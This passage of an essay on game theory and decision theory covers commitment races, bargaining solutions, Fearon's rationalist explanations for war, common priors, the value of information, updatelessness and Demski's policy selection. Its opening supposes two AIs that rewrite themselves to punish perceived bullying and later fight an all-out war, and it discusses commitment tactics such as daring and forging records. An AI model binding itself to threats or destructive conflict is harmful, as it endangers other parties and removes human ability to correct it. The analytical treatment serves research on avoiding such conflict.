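Drivers who dare are trying to get the better of each other, but agents who want only a fair outcome can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo gives an example in *The Commitment Races problem*. Two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

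Both solutions are rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other gained nothing, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice's payoff, *u*₁, is the fraction of the money she receives. Bob cares most about his first few dollars, and his payoff, *u*₂, is the square root of his fraction. If they divide all the money, then

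*u*₂ = √(1 − *u*₁).

The Nash solution maximizes *u*₁ × √(1 − *u*₁). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − *u*₁) = *u*₁, so *u*₁ is 2/3. Alice's payoff is 0.667 and Bob's is 0.577, so she gets $66.67 and he gets $33.33.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Alice and Bob must receive equal payoffs because the most either could get is 1. Solving *u* = √(1 − *u*) gives *u* ≈ 0.618, so Alice gets $61.80 and Bob gets $38.20.

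Alice therefore does better under Nash's rule and Bob under the other. If each insists on the rule that favours them, Alice demands $66.67 and Bob demands $38.20. Together they demand $4.87 more than the $100 available, so no division can satisfy both and they lose the whole $100. The table gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob claims his Nash share | Bob claims his Kalai-Smorodinsky share |
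|---|---|---|
| **Alice claims her Nash share** | 0.667, 0.577 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice claims her Kalai-Smorodinsky share** | 0.618, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 |

In the bottom left cell, each claims the smaller of their two possible shares, and $4.87 is left over.

This has much the same form as Chicken, with insisting on the favourable rule in place of daring. Alice should insist if she thinks the chance that Bob will also insist is below 7.3%, and Bob's corresponding threshold is 6.6%. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will insist, Alice expects 0.633 from insisting and 0.618 from giving way, while Bob expects 0.587 from insisting and 0.577 from giving way. They therefore both insist and get nothing.

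Kokotajlo's AIs chose their rules years before they met, so they couldn't simply have picked the rule that suited them and called it fair. Which rule favours which party depends on what there is to divide. Suppose a law now prevents Bob from taking more than $64, so his payoff can't exceed 0.8. The Nash solution stays the same, because the division it selected is still available and still has the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes to 0.693 for Alice and 0.554 for Bob, because his maximum has fallen and each party gets the same fraction of their own maximum. Alice would now prefer the rule that Bob was insisting on. An agent that must choose a rule before it knows what it will be bargaining over can't tell which one will serve it better.

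Each rule also has a principled argument for it. Defenders of Nash's rule argue that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't affect the outcome. Defenders of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule argue that a party shouldn't end up worse off, as it can under Nash's rule, when its opportunities improve at every level of payoff to the other party and the other party's maximum stays the same. Two thoughtful agents could disagree about which argument is stronger.

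DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of agents and therefore carry less risk. That is plausible, and it applies to the original division. If Alice and Bob each chose one of the two rules by an independent coin flip, only one of the four combinations would lead to conflict. But a one in four chance of losing everything is still high for two agents who both want to be fair.

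### Conflict between well-informed agents

There are several possible answers to who was at fault in a conflict like this. Both sides may have had accurate beliefs and been unlucky. Each side's beliefs may have been defensible but incompatible with the other's. Both may have overlooked the possibility that led to the conflict. Or one side may have been careless.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the best-known account of how well-informed agents can end up fighting. It starts from the puzzle that war destroys things the two sides could have shared. In its example, two players bargain over $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning all the money. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

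More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two states *c*_A and *c*_B, as fractions of the prize. If neither minds risk, A prefers peace if its share is greater than *p* − *c*_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than *p* + *c*_B. The range of deals that both prefer to war has a width of *c*_A + *c*_B, so such a deal exists whenever war is costly. To explain war between rational states, we therefore have to show why they didn't find such a deal or couldn't rely on it.

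Fearon defends two explanations. One is that states have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and have reason to misrepresent it. The other is that they can't commit to keeping a deal. He finds another explanation, that the prize might be impossible to divide, less convincing because states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to other issues.

Private information leads to war through what Powell (2006) calls a trade-off between risk and return. The more a state offers, the more likely the other is to accept, but the less it keeps for itself. Suppose A can make B a single offer in Fearon's example. A knows that war would cost it $20 but doesn't know whether it would cost B $20 or only $5. If B's cost is high, B will accept $30. If it is low, B will fight unless it gets at least $45. A can offer $45 and keep $55 for certain. Or it can offer $30, keep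 $70 if B accepts, and get $30 from fighting if B refuses. If B's cost is high with probability *h*, the lower offer is worth

70*h* + 30(1 − *h*) = 30 + 40*h*,

which is more than $55 if *h* is above 62.5%. At 80%, it is worth $62. A therefore makes the lower offer, and war follows 20% of the time.

B can't prevent the war by announcing that its own cost is low. A high-cost B would say the same thing to get $45, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves more generally that a costless announcement leaves the risk of war unchanged as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. He finds the same problem in July 1914, when German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate its resolve and so gave little weight to its warnings that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia.

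In the example, A's estimate of 80% may be exactly right, and both states may know it. A would make the same offer again given the same information. The conflict is bad luck in an equilibrium with shared priors, like the crash that happens on average once in 361 meetings when each driver dares with probability 1/19. The example shows that rational agents with accurate beliefs can end in conflict, but it doesn't explain how Alice and Bob can crash every time.

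In Fearon's other explanation, war happens because a state can't bind itself to a promise. A state that is growing stronger may want to promise its weaker rival that it won't exploit its future power. Nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so the rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a better chance of winning. Better ways of making binding promises could therefore prevent some of these wars, but they could also give agents the means to start a commitment race, in which conflict happens because both sides can bind themselves.

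### Beliefs that don't fit together

Alice assigns a 5% probability to Bob daring, and Bob assigns the same probability to Alice daring. These are probabilities of different events, so the matching figures don't mean that Alice and Bob share a prior. Each estimate is coherent on its own, but together they ensure that both dare and crash. Whether agents in this position can both be rational has long been disputed.

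Fearon shows that such a mismatch can rule out any deal. If fighting over the $100 costs each player $20 and both are certain of winning, neither will accept less than $80, so no deal is possible. Even when they are less confident, there is no deal that both prefer to fighting once each is at least 70% sure of winning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought that they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. These estimates added up to well over 100%, so they could not both be right. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to private information, because Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own.

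He doesn't think two fully rational states with the same information could disagree in this way. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should have the same beliefs about it. Game theorists usually build this into their models as the common-prior assumption, which says that every agent starts from the same prior and updates it on what that agent has learned. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes it as the view that people are "created equal" in the probabilities they assign before they have any information.

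The assumption makes a large difference in Chicken. Two drivers with a common prior can still both arrive at 5% and crash, if each has private information that happens to mislead them. But this can't happen often. Each driver dares only when, on their own information, the other has at most a 1/19 chance of daring. By the shared prior, then, at most one in 19 of the occasions on which Alice dares can end in a crash, and the same is true of Bob. If they crash with probability *c*, each must dare with a probability of at least 19*c*. The probability that at least one of them dares is then at least

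19*c* + 19*c* − *c* = 37*c*.

Since this can't be more than 1, the probability of a crash is at most 1/37, or about 2.7%. Without a common prior there is no such limit, and Alice and Bob can crash at every meeting.

So whether frequent disaster requires an error depends largely on whether having different priors is an error. Hanson (2006) reports that some theorists think common priors follow from common knowledge that everyone is rational, while others find this argument unconvincing. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in what they want but not in their initial probabilities, when standard expected utility theory derives both separately for each person. The mathematician Robert Aumann is the assumption's best-known defender, but Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, criticizes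 his defence as purely formal.

The common prior assumption is demanding. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proves that the combinations of beliefs that satisfy it have measure zero among all the beliefs that players might have about one another. Roughly speaking, beliefs picked at random would have no chance of being consistent with a common prior. But beliefs don't arise at random. Agents that have learned from the same long record of bargaining may have nearly the same beliefs, just as clocks agree because people set them by the same signal. Agents that come from different designers and meet only once may have had no common source to learn from.

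Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Suppose Alice learns that her designers chose her low estimate of other drivers' stubbornness more or less arbitrarily, and that another team would have chosen a higher one. If she has no reason to think her own designers knew better, it is hard to see why she should trust their estimate. She then has a good reason to reconsider, but this helps only if she thinks about where her prior came from before she commits.

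If rationality requires a common prior, Alice and Bob are not both fully rational, but neither has made an obvious error. Each driver's beliefs obey the laws of probability, so Alice could find the mismatch only by comparing her beliefs with Bob's. Aumann proved that rational agents with a common prior can't go on disagreeing about the probability of an event once their estimates are common knowledge, but the two drivers haven't exchanged estimates. They also have reason not to do so honestly. If Alice can persuade Bob that she is sure he will swerve, he should expect her to dare, and he will want to swerve.

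Two sides may disagree because the world is too complicated to analyse fully. Fearon classifies such disagreements as bounded rationality rather than rationality in the strict sense, but he suspects that they may cause more disputes about relative strength than private information does. If private information were often the cause, a government that saw its opponent stand firm should conclude that the opponent was stronger than it had thought. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis. So the kind of mismatch that makes Alice and Bob crash may be common among real decision makers, even if Fearon would not call it strictly rational.

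### Overlooked possibilities and ignored evidence

An agent can also go wrong because it never considered a possibility, even if its probabilities for everything it did consider are excellent. Suppose neither of Kokotajlo's AIs had thought of the other's standard of fairness. The first would see no risk in resisting any demand above the Nash solution, because it wouldn't expect a fair-minded agent to make one. DiGiovanni accepts that agents could avoid a conflict caused in this way if they can revise a commitment when they become aware of an option they had missed. But even when both AIs know about both standards, each may still prefer to insist on its own.

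An overlooked possibility explains a conflict only if the agents would have acted differently had they noticed it, and this can be hard to tell. Fearon mentions the Franco-Prussian war, which grew out of a dispute over which of two princes should take the Spanish throne. Probably nobody thought of letting them take turns, perhaps with three years for one and one year for the other, which would in principle have made the throne divisible. But Fearon adds that this would have violated so many conventions that it couldn't have worked, so thinking of it wouldn't have prevented the war.

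Carelessness is different, because the agent had relevant information and ignored it. Suppose Alice has a record of 100 earlier drivers, 20 of whom dared, and has no reason to think Bob is unlike them. If she still thinks he has a 5% chance of daring, she expects −0.5 from daring. Her evidence supports 20%, which makes daring worth −2 and swerving −0.6. If Bob can't respond to what she learns, ignoring the record gains her nothing and is plainly an error.

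Some real conflicts look like this. Fearon cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who thought that wars often begin when moods with no basis in fact make both sides optimistic. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how this would have ended if she could have made any commitment credible. He also recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

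The difficult cases lie between ignoring evidence and declining to look for more. If Alice avoids studying Bob because he might exploit what she learns, she may be making a sensible trade-off. But that doesn't excuse every gap in her knowledge. She could learn how often strangers dare in general without learning anything Bob could use against her, and knowing this might save her from a crash. The more clearly a piece of information is both safe and useful in this way, the more careless it is to commit without it.

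### If the other driver thinks alike

The strongest objection to the argument is that Alice should have expected the crash. If she finds the case for daring convincing, and Bob is as intelligent as she is and in the same position, he will probably find it convincing too, so she shouldn't expect him to yield.

This is especially awkward for an agent that commits early because it believes it is in a race. Alice hurries because Bob has a reason to commit, so she has little reason to assume that he hasn't noticed it. To justify her 5%, she needs to believe that she and Bob differ in a relevant way, perhaps because she started thinking about the problem sooner. Bob may also believe that he started sooner, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

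The objection is easy to quantify if Alice treats what she decides as a guide to what Bob will decide. Let *m* be the probability that he reasons so much like her that he will do whatever she does. Otherwise, he dares with probability *q* regardless of her choice. Daring is then worth −10*m* − 10*q*(1 − *m*) to her, and swerving is worth −*m*/2 − (1 − *m*)(1 + *q*)/2. Daring is better only if

*m* < (0.5 − 9.5*q*)/(10 − 9.5*q*).

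| Probability *q* that Bob dares if he reasons independently | Daring is better only if *m* is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 4.1% |
| 3% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.26% |

In the original example, where *q* is 5%, a chance of about 1 in 380 that Bob will mirror her is enough to make swerving the better choice. Even if she is certain that an independent Bob would swerve, she should swerve once the chance that he will mirror her passes 5%. If she knows that he is an exact copy, swerving is clearly better, because if both dare with probability *x*, each expects −0.5 − 9.5*x*², which is highest when *x* is zero.

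The objection therefore succeeds against drivers who know that they reason alike, and with payoffs like these they needn't be very sure of it. It is weaker when conflict does less harm. If each driver lost 2 in a crash instead of 10, and an independent Bob was certain to swerve, Alice could dare as long as *m* was below 25%.

The calculation also assumes that Alice should count the connection between her choice and Bob's even though neither causes the other. If she followed causal decision theory, she would ask only how likely he is to dare, and the objection would then apply to her prediction. If Bob finds the argument for daring convincing, she should swerve. But he can work this out too, so he should expect her to swerve and should dare after all, which she can also foresee. If both reason in exactly the same way, neither can be certain that the other will dare or that the other will swerve.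 The only belief they can both consistently hold is that the other will dare with probability 1/19. The probability of a crash then falls from 1 to 1/361.

DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will be similar enough for the objection to apply generally. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents. An agent whose opponents mostly gave way will have good evidence for being demanding, while one that met stubborn opponents will have learned to be cautious. How well a bargaining method works depends on the opponent, so there may be no single best method for all capable agents to discover.

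These are good reasons to doubt that two arbitrary agents will always make the same choice. But with the payoffs used here, daring makes sense only if the probability that the other agent makes the same choice is below 5%, and these reasons alone don't justify a probability that low. An agent that knows little about its opponent should therefore find it hard to defend a commitment to dare, unless it has a specific reason to think the opponent is different.

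Expecting the other side to reason as they do should make two drivers cautious, but in the clash over fairness it makes both agents more confident. Suppose Alice adopts Nash's rule because she finds the argument for it convincing, and she assumes that other careful agents reason as she does. She will then expect Bob to adopt Nash's rule too, which would make their demands compatible, so she sees no danger in insisting. Bob, who finds the argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule convincing, can reassure himself in the same way. To avoid the conflict, Alice would have to consider that an equally careful agent might reach a different view of what is fair. If she doesn't, she will take Bob's claim to $38.20 for bullying and refuse it, as she committed herself to do.

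## Whether an agent can learn freely and keep its bargaining power

Alice and Bob might have avoided their clash over fairness if each had studied the other before committing. But an agent that studies its opponent may conclude that it should give way, and an opponent that foresees this can take advantage of it. Ideally, an agent could learn freely without becoming exploitable in this way. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no general method achieves this. His argument applies when others can predict how an agent will use information, whereas for an agent on its own, free information never lowers expected value.

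### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts, and the value of each act depends on which of several hypotheses is true. Let *u*ᵢⱼ be the value of act *j* if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. If the agent chooses now, it takes the act with the highest expected value, which is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

It could instead make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, and then take the act that is best by its revised probabilities. Before it looks, it can expect

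Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

Good proved that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. An agent that looks can choose a different act for each result, but it can also choose the same act for all of them, which gives it what it would have had without looking. So it can't expect to do worse, and it expects to do better unless a single act is best whatever the result.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to several earlier writers, including Hosiasson, a Polish logician. One of her examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can take pictures only in fine weather. Suppose the trip earns him $100 if it is fine and costs him $60 if it rains, and the two are equally likely. Going is worth $20 on average, so he goes. Now suppose he can read a free forecast that is right three times out of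 four. If it predicts fine weather, going is worth $60 on average. If it predicts rain, going would lose him $20 on average, so he stays home. Reading the forecast before deciding therefore raises his average gain from $20 to $30.

Good's proof uses a standard framework in which the agent is uncertain about matters outside its control, such as the weather, which doesn't change when the agent checks a forecast. The same probabilities P(Hᵢ) appear in the formulas for deciding now and for looking first. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's presuppositions. In bargaining, the presupposition most likely to fail is that looking doesn't change the probabilities.

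### How free information can hurt

Suppose again that the other driver is stubborn with probability 5% and otherwise a perfect predictor of Alice's policy. Always daring is then worth −0.5 to her, since the predictor swerves. She might reason, as Good's theorem suggests, that she should look at his move first. By her current probabilities, he will dare 5% of the time, when she can swerve and lose only 1, and she can dare safely the rest of the time. Looking first would then be worth −0.05.

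But the predictor foresees that she will look and give way, so he dares too. Alice gets −1, which is 0.5 less than she would have got without the free information. The comparison went wrong because her probability of meeting a daring driver is 5% if she ignores his move and 100% if she responds to it.

This can happen even if Bob has no extraordinary powers of prediction. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that when moving first is an advantage, the second player is worse off for seeing the first move. If Bob moves first and knows that Alice will see his move, he dares and she gets −1. If he knows that she can't see it, the game is equivalent to the simultaneous one. In the equilibrium where each dares with probability 1/19, her expected payoff is about −0.53.

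*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of games in which information helps both players, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are the only class that avoids these effects, and only under certain conditions. Chicken isn't zero-sum, because a crash hurts both drivers.

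Alice is harmed by what others know about her rather than by what she learns. If she could look without the predictor foreseeing it, he would still swerve, and she would get the −0.05 she hoped for. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, makes a similar but more general point. He argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games. When he places both situations inside one larger game and improves only one player's information, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium. This is reassuring for an agent that can learn in secret, but it doesn't help Alice if her opponent has her source code and can work out that she will look.

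### Soto's argument

Soto extends the problem from looking to thinking. An agent that might face the mugging with a digit of pi has a reason not to let its later choices depend on the digit, but knowing the digit may help it elsewhere. The same conflict arises for every mathematical fact it could work out, including facts about how other agents reason. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. If an agent lets its act depend on a piece of information, it can choose the act that suits the facts.
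2. If others can predict how its act will depend on that information, they may be able to steer it.
3. Which effect matters more depends on what the others are like, and the agent has to judge this by its prior.
4. A procedure for selecting which information to use either depends on the information or doesn't. If it does, others may be able to steer the selection. If it doesn't, the agent is already updateless about that information.
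5. So no procedure gives an agent, whatever its prior, both the full benefit of learning and full protection from being steered.

The fourth step is that Alice can still lose bargaining power if she learns everything first and then decides what to use. Suppose she studies Bob thoroughly and plans to ignore his daring unless she finds that he really is stubborn. If Bob can foresee this plan and make himself stubborn, or convincingly appear so, she will give way. She could avoid this by ignoring his daring whatever she finds, but then what she learns about him doesn't affect what she does.

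However, others can steer Alice only through information they can influence. Bob can't change the weather, so she can safely drive more cautiously on ice. She can also safely read his code if his type was fixed before he could take her into account and he can't disguise it. The conclusion is therefore that an agent needs some prior view of which information is safe, and that this view may be wrong. The argument doesn't show that most learning is dangerous. Soto accepts that agents may find areas of thought that are usually safe, and that a method could work very well against the opponents an agent actually meets.

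Alice can also reduce the conflict by responding only partly to what she sees. Suppose she always dares against a driver who swerves, but against a driver who dares she uses a random device and dares only 11% of the time. The predictor can foresee this policy but not the result of the device. If he dares, he expects −10 × 0.11 = −1.1, which is worse than the −1 he gets by swerving, so he swerves. Against a stubborn driver, Alice now expects

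0.11 × (−10) + 0.89 × (−1) = −1.99,

instead of −10. If 5% of drivers are stubborn, her policy is worth about −0.10, compared with −0.5 for always daring and −1 for always giving way. It is better than giving way as long as fewer than about half of drivers are stubborn, whereas always daring required fewer than a tenth.

This is a large improvement, but how well Alice does still depends on her prior. If the predictor would lose only 5 in a crash, she would have to dare more than 20% of the time to deter him. If she dared only 11% of the time, he would dare, and she would do worse than if she had simply given way.

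### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected to the idea that updateless agents should refuse to learn things or be terrified of information. He argued that a rational agent should never be in that position unless some perverse agent punishes it specifically for having learned something. The punisher would lose value by doing this and shouldn't be able to gain by it, since punishing for gain wouldn't be perverse.

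According to Yudkowsky, an updateless agent simply reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted. That reaction may not be the best one for the situation taken alone, but an updateless agent doesn't choose by that standard. Learning doesn't make it act against its past self or stop it coordinating with the selves it would have been in other situations, so it is protected from being harmed by information and never needs to stay ignorant.

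In the examples so far, an agent can learn freely and keep its bargaining power. If Alice's policy is to dare whatever she sees, she can watch the other driver as closely as she likes and still expect −0.5. Likewise, an agent can pay Omega and still calculate the digit of pi to win a straight bet, as Slepnev wanted. An agent has a reason to avoid information only if it can't trust itself to keep to its policy once it knows more.

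Soto agreed, and conceded that he might have caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared. He restated his claim in terms of which acts should depend on which information. An updateless agent must decide this from its prior, before it has the information, and may decide wrongly. Agents with different priors will also decide differently, so their policies may conflict, as two standards of fairness can.

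To see what can go wrong, suppose Alice can consult a record of how earlier drivers behaved. She thinks it equally likely that 2% or 14% of drivers are stubborn, which makes 8% on average. If she ignores the record, her best policy is always to dare, which is worth −0.8. If the record is honest, she can do better by daring when it shows 2% and giving way when it shows 14%:

0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6.

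But predictors want her to give way, so if they can forge the record, they will make it show 14% every time, and she will get −1. If the probability that they can forge it is *g*, relying on the record is worth −0.6 − 0.4*g*, so she should rely on it only if *g* is below 50%.

An updateless Alice can read the record in either case, as Yudkowsky says. But she can't decide from its contents whether to rely on it, because a forger would write it with that in mind. If she puts *g* at 80% when the record is honest, she will drive on despite good evidence that 14% of drivers are stubborn. By that figure, her expected payoff is −1.4, when she could have had −1.

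Yudkowsky's reply therefore removes the reason for staying ignorant, but it doesn't specify which policy the agent should adopt. It also assumes that the past self had some wish about how to react. This assumption is easy to grant for a coin toss, but much harder for a discovery the past self couldn't have understood.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

One compromise proposed in the same debate is for an agent to update on everything it works out but on nothing it merely observes. The table shows what this would mean in four cases, assuming the agent's prior favours paying Omega and always daring.

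| Case | Updates on everything | Updates on computations only | Updates on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging with a coin | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging with a digit it has calculated | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Chicken, after seeing the other driver dare | Swerves | Dares | Dares |
| Chicken, after calculating that the other driver will dare | Swerves | Swerves | Dares |

An agent of this kind has the advantage of always acting on its best reasoning. It never has to stick to a conclusion that a few more seconds of thought would have overturned, or bargain on behalf of worlds where arithmetic is different. It still benefits from choosing updatelessly when it is uncertain about empirical facts, as in Nesov's original mugging.

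In return, the agent gives up an expected $4,950 in the mugging that uses a digit of pi, and it would refuse Dai's swap of universes. It also gives way in Chicken to any opponent whose daring it can calculate, and an opponent will dare if it knows this. The defence of the compromise is that muggings based on mathematical facts are probably rare. Soto replies that the mugging itself may be rare, but bargaining often has the same form. Giving up the advantage would be sensible if everyone else did too, but an agent can't assume they will.

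A defender can add that an agent that knows a mugging is coming could write a successor that pays, and do so before calculating the digit. This recovers the $4,950, but it undermines the main attraction of the compromise by bringing back the pressure to commit early. If the agent can bind itself before thinking about a digit, it can also bind itself to dare before thinking about Bob, and its present probabilities may give it just as good a reason to do so.

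Another question is where computation ends and observation begins. Soto appeals to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that there is a sharp boundary between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is. A programmer can draw the line without settling that dispute. She can specify a prior over possible worlds and a channel through which observations arrive, and count everything the agent does internally as computation.

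That line is clear enough to program, but it gives odd results. Suppose one agent calculates the trillionth digit of pi and another looks it up in a reliable table. Both know the same fact, yet the first refuses to pay Omega and the second pays, at least until it checks the table by calculating the digit itself. Similarly, if Alice watches Bob's program run on his screen, she has observed that it dares, but if she runs a copy herself, she has computed it. Bob can turn her observation into a computation by sending her his code with a short proof of what it does, since checking a proof is a computation.

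In bargaining, whether Alice can safely learn a fact depends on whether others chose it with her response in mind. She can observe the weather without risk, since nobody can steer it, but computing the output of Bob's program may be dangerous, because he may have designed that output for her to find. A rule based on whether she observed or computed a fact will therefore sometimes protect her from harmless facts and expose her to dangerous ones.

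### Delegating to a more knowledgeable self

To be updateless about mathematics as well as observations, an agent's earlier self has to control a later self that knows more. Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why this is harder than being updateless about a coin flip.

In the simple models where updateless choice is well defined, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world. Because it is as capable at the beginning as it will ever be, it can choose a policy for every situation then, and its later selves can follow that policy without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics can't do this. A policy that covered every combination of odd and even for just 40 digits of pi would need more than a trillion entries, and the agent can't foresee most of the facts it will one day prove.

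The early self therefore has to choose a complicated program to run later, which amounts to handing control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this with people trying to direct an AI more capable than themselves. For the agent to remain consistent over time, it needs a core that is simple enough for the early self to understand and that still governs the late self. Garrabrant doesn't say how to build one, but his account shows why telling an agent to do what its past self would have wanted isn't enough. The past self may be unable to work out what it wants done with discoveries it can't understand.

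A method of delegating in this way appeared a few weeks later, in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, the market of prices for mathematical statements, at two stages. Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor for *n* steps. It does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*).
2. Using these early prices as probabilities, it estimates how well it would do with each of a range of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the late prices as input and returns an act.
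3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate, apart from rare occasions when it tries one at random to learn what happens.
4. It runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, gives the resulting prices to the selected policy, and does what the policy returns.

In symbols, the selected policy is

*p*\* = argmaxₚ E_*f*(*n*)[*U* | policy = *p*],

and the act is *p*\*(Pₙ), where *U* is the value of the outcome and Pₙ stands for the late prices. One possible choice for *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n*, which is about 14 when *n* is a million. The agent thus gets the use of a million steps of thought, but 14 steps decide how it will use them.

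In the mugging with a digit of pi, the early prices put the chance of an even digit near 1/2, so the agent selects a policy of paying. It still pays after the late prices reveal the digit. This works only if the digit is too hard for the inductor to determine in *f*(*n*) steps. A slower-growing *f* makes the agent pay on easier digits too, but Demski warns that the agent must then accept "crazier possibilities", because it chooses its policy after less thought.

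Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent is hurt by being cleverer than its predictor. The predictor leaves $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box if it expects the agent to take only that one. The agent can think for longer than the predictor, so it can work out what the predictor has done. If it then reasons that taking both boxes always adds $1,000, the predictor can foresee this habit and will leave the second box empty. With policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at a stage the predictor can simulate. It chooses to take only the second box and gets the million, provided *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with the predictor's thinking time.

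The predictor is to this agent what a driver who moves first is to Alice, so the result is encouraging for bargaining. But the predictor has no interests of its own, and much less is known about what happens when both sides select policies this way. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski guesses that each agent might cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other cooperating. He notes that this isn't an equilibrium, since each would gain by cooperating a little less. He also expects the outcome to change dramatically if the two agents have different functions *f*.

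The commitment race returns in the choice of when to select a policy. Suppose Alice selects her policy after 14 steps and Bob selects his after 1,000. Bob has time to simulate her selection and respond to it, so Alice is first in logical time. In Chicken, she can dare and expect him to swerve. Bob's designer would then have wanted him to select after 10 steps, and Alice's designer would have wanted her to select after 5. If both select very early, neither knows much about the other, and both may dare.

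### How long to think before choosing a policy

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it depends on a good choice of *f* but provides no way to make one. The early prices must be sensible enough to judge policies by, but the agent must stop before it learns whatever it should be updateless about. His results also concern the limit as *n* grows, so they don't establish how well an agent would do with any particular amount of time.

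Several people proposed ways round this in the comments. Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested another level, in which the inductor after *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps decides how to use its beliefs after *f*(*n*) steps. If *f* is a logarithm and *n* is a million, the inductor after fewer than three steps decides how to use its beliefs after 14. Soto replied that extra levels protect better against harmful information, but only by leaving the basic decision to a very early and very ignorant selector. It is still unclear how fast *f* should grow.

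Demski would prefer to use human intuitions to decide which facts an agent should be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that people don't regard as existing, such as the staples maximizer in a universe that arithmetic rules out. An AI that isn't updateless enough could miss out on valuable cooperation. Relying on intuitions is a reasonable way to choose *f* for a particular agent, but two agents whose designers have different intuitions would still have different functions.

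Policy selection fails on at least one problem, Troll Bridge, however slowly *f* grows. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses on one of its random trials, so crossing deliberately is safe. But suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would never cross deliberately, so any crossing would be on a random trial. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would in fact lead to 0.

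The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, then crossing leads to 0. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove its conclusion. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0 and doesn't cross, except on random trials, when the troll makes sure that crossing does lead to 0. Demski offered this argument only as a sketch. Paul Christiano, another researcher, commented on the post that he didn't believe it, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking. If the argument holds, a small *f* delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it, so choosing *f* well is necessary but not always enough.

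The agent also can't keep thinking about which policy to use. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* acknowledges that the selected policy is locked in for the decision at hand, and that even if this policy is clever enough to imitate better ones, it isn't guaranteed to do so. The selector does learn over a series of decisions, because *f*(*n*) grows with *n*. If *f* is the natural logarithm and the inductor takes 20 steps to settle a certain digit, the agent will pay Omega on that digit while *n* is below about 485 million and refuse after that.

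Soto describes this as a small agent that advises a larger one and learns much more slowly. He thinks this describes real agents better than complete updatelessness does, and that any problem it can't solve is unsolvable in principle. The second claim is stronger than his argument supports. The trade-off rules out a method that works for every prior, but it doesn't show that slow learning is the best available compromise for a given prior.

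### Partial updatelessness as a set of choices

The function *f* treats updatelessness as if it were a single setting for how much an agent thinks before it chooses. Soto also built a formal model in which an agent decides separately whether to update on each piece of information. In this model, an agent updates on a piece of information if changing that information would change what the agent does. This definition is broader than the usual one, since even an updateless agent counts as updating on a light if it pushes a different button for each colour.

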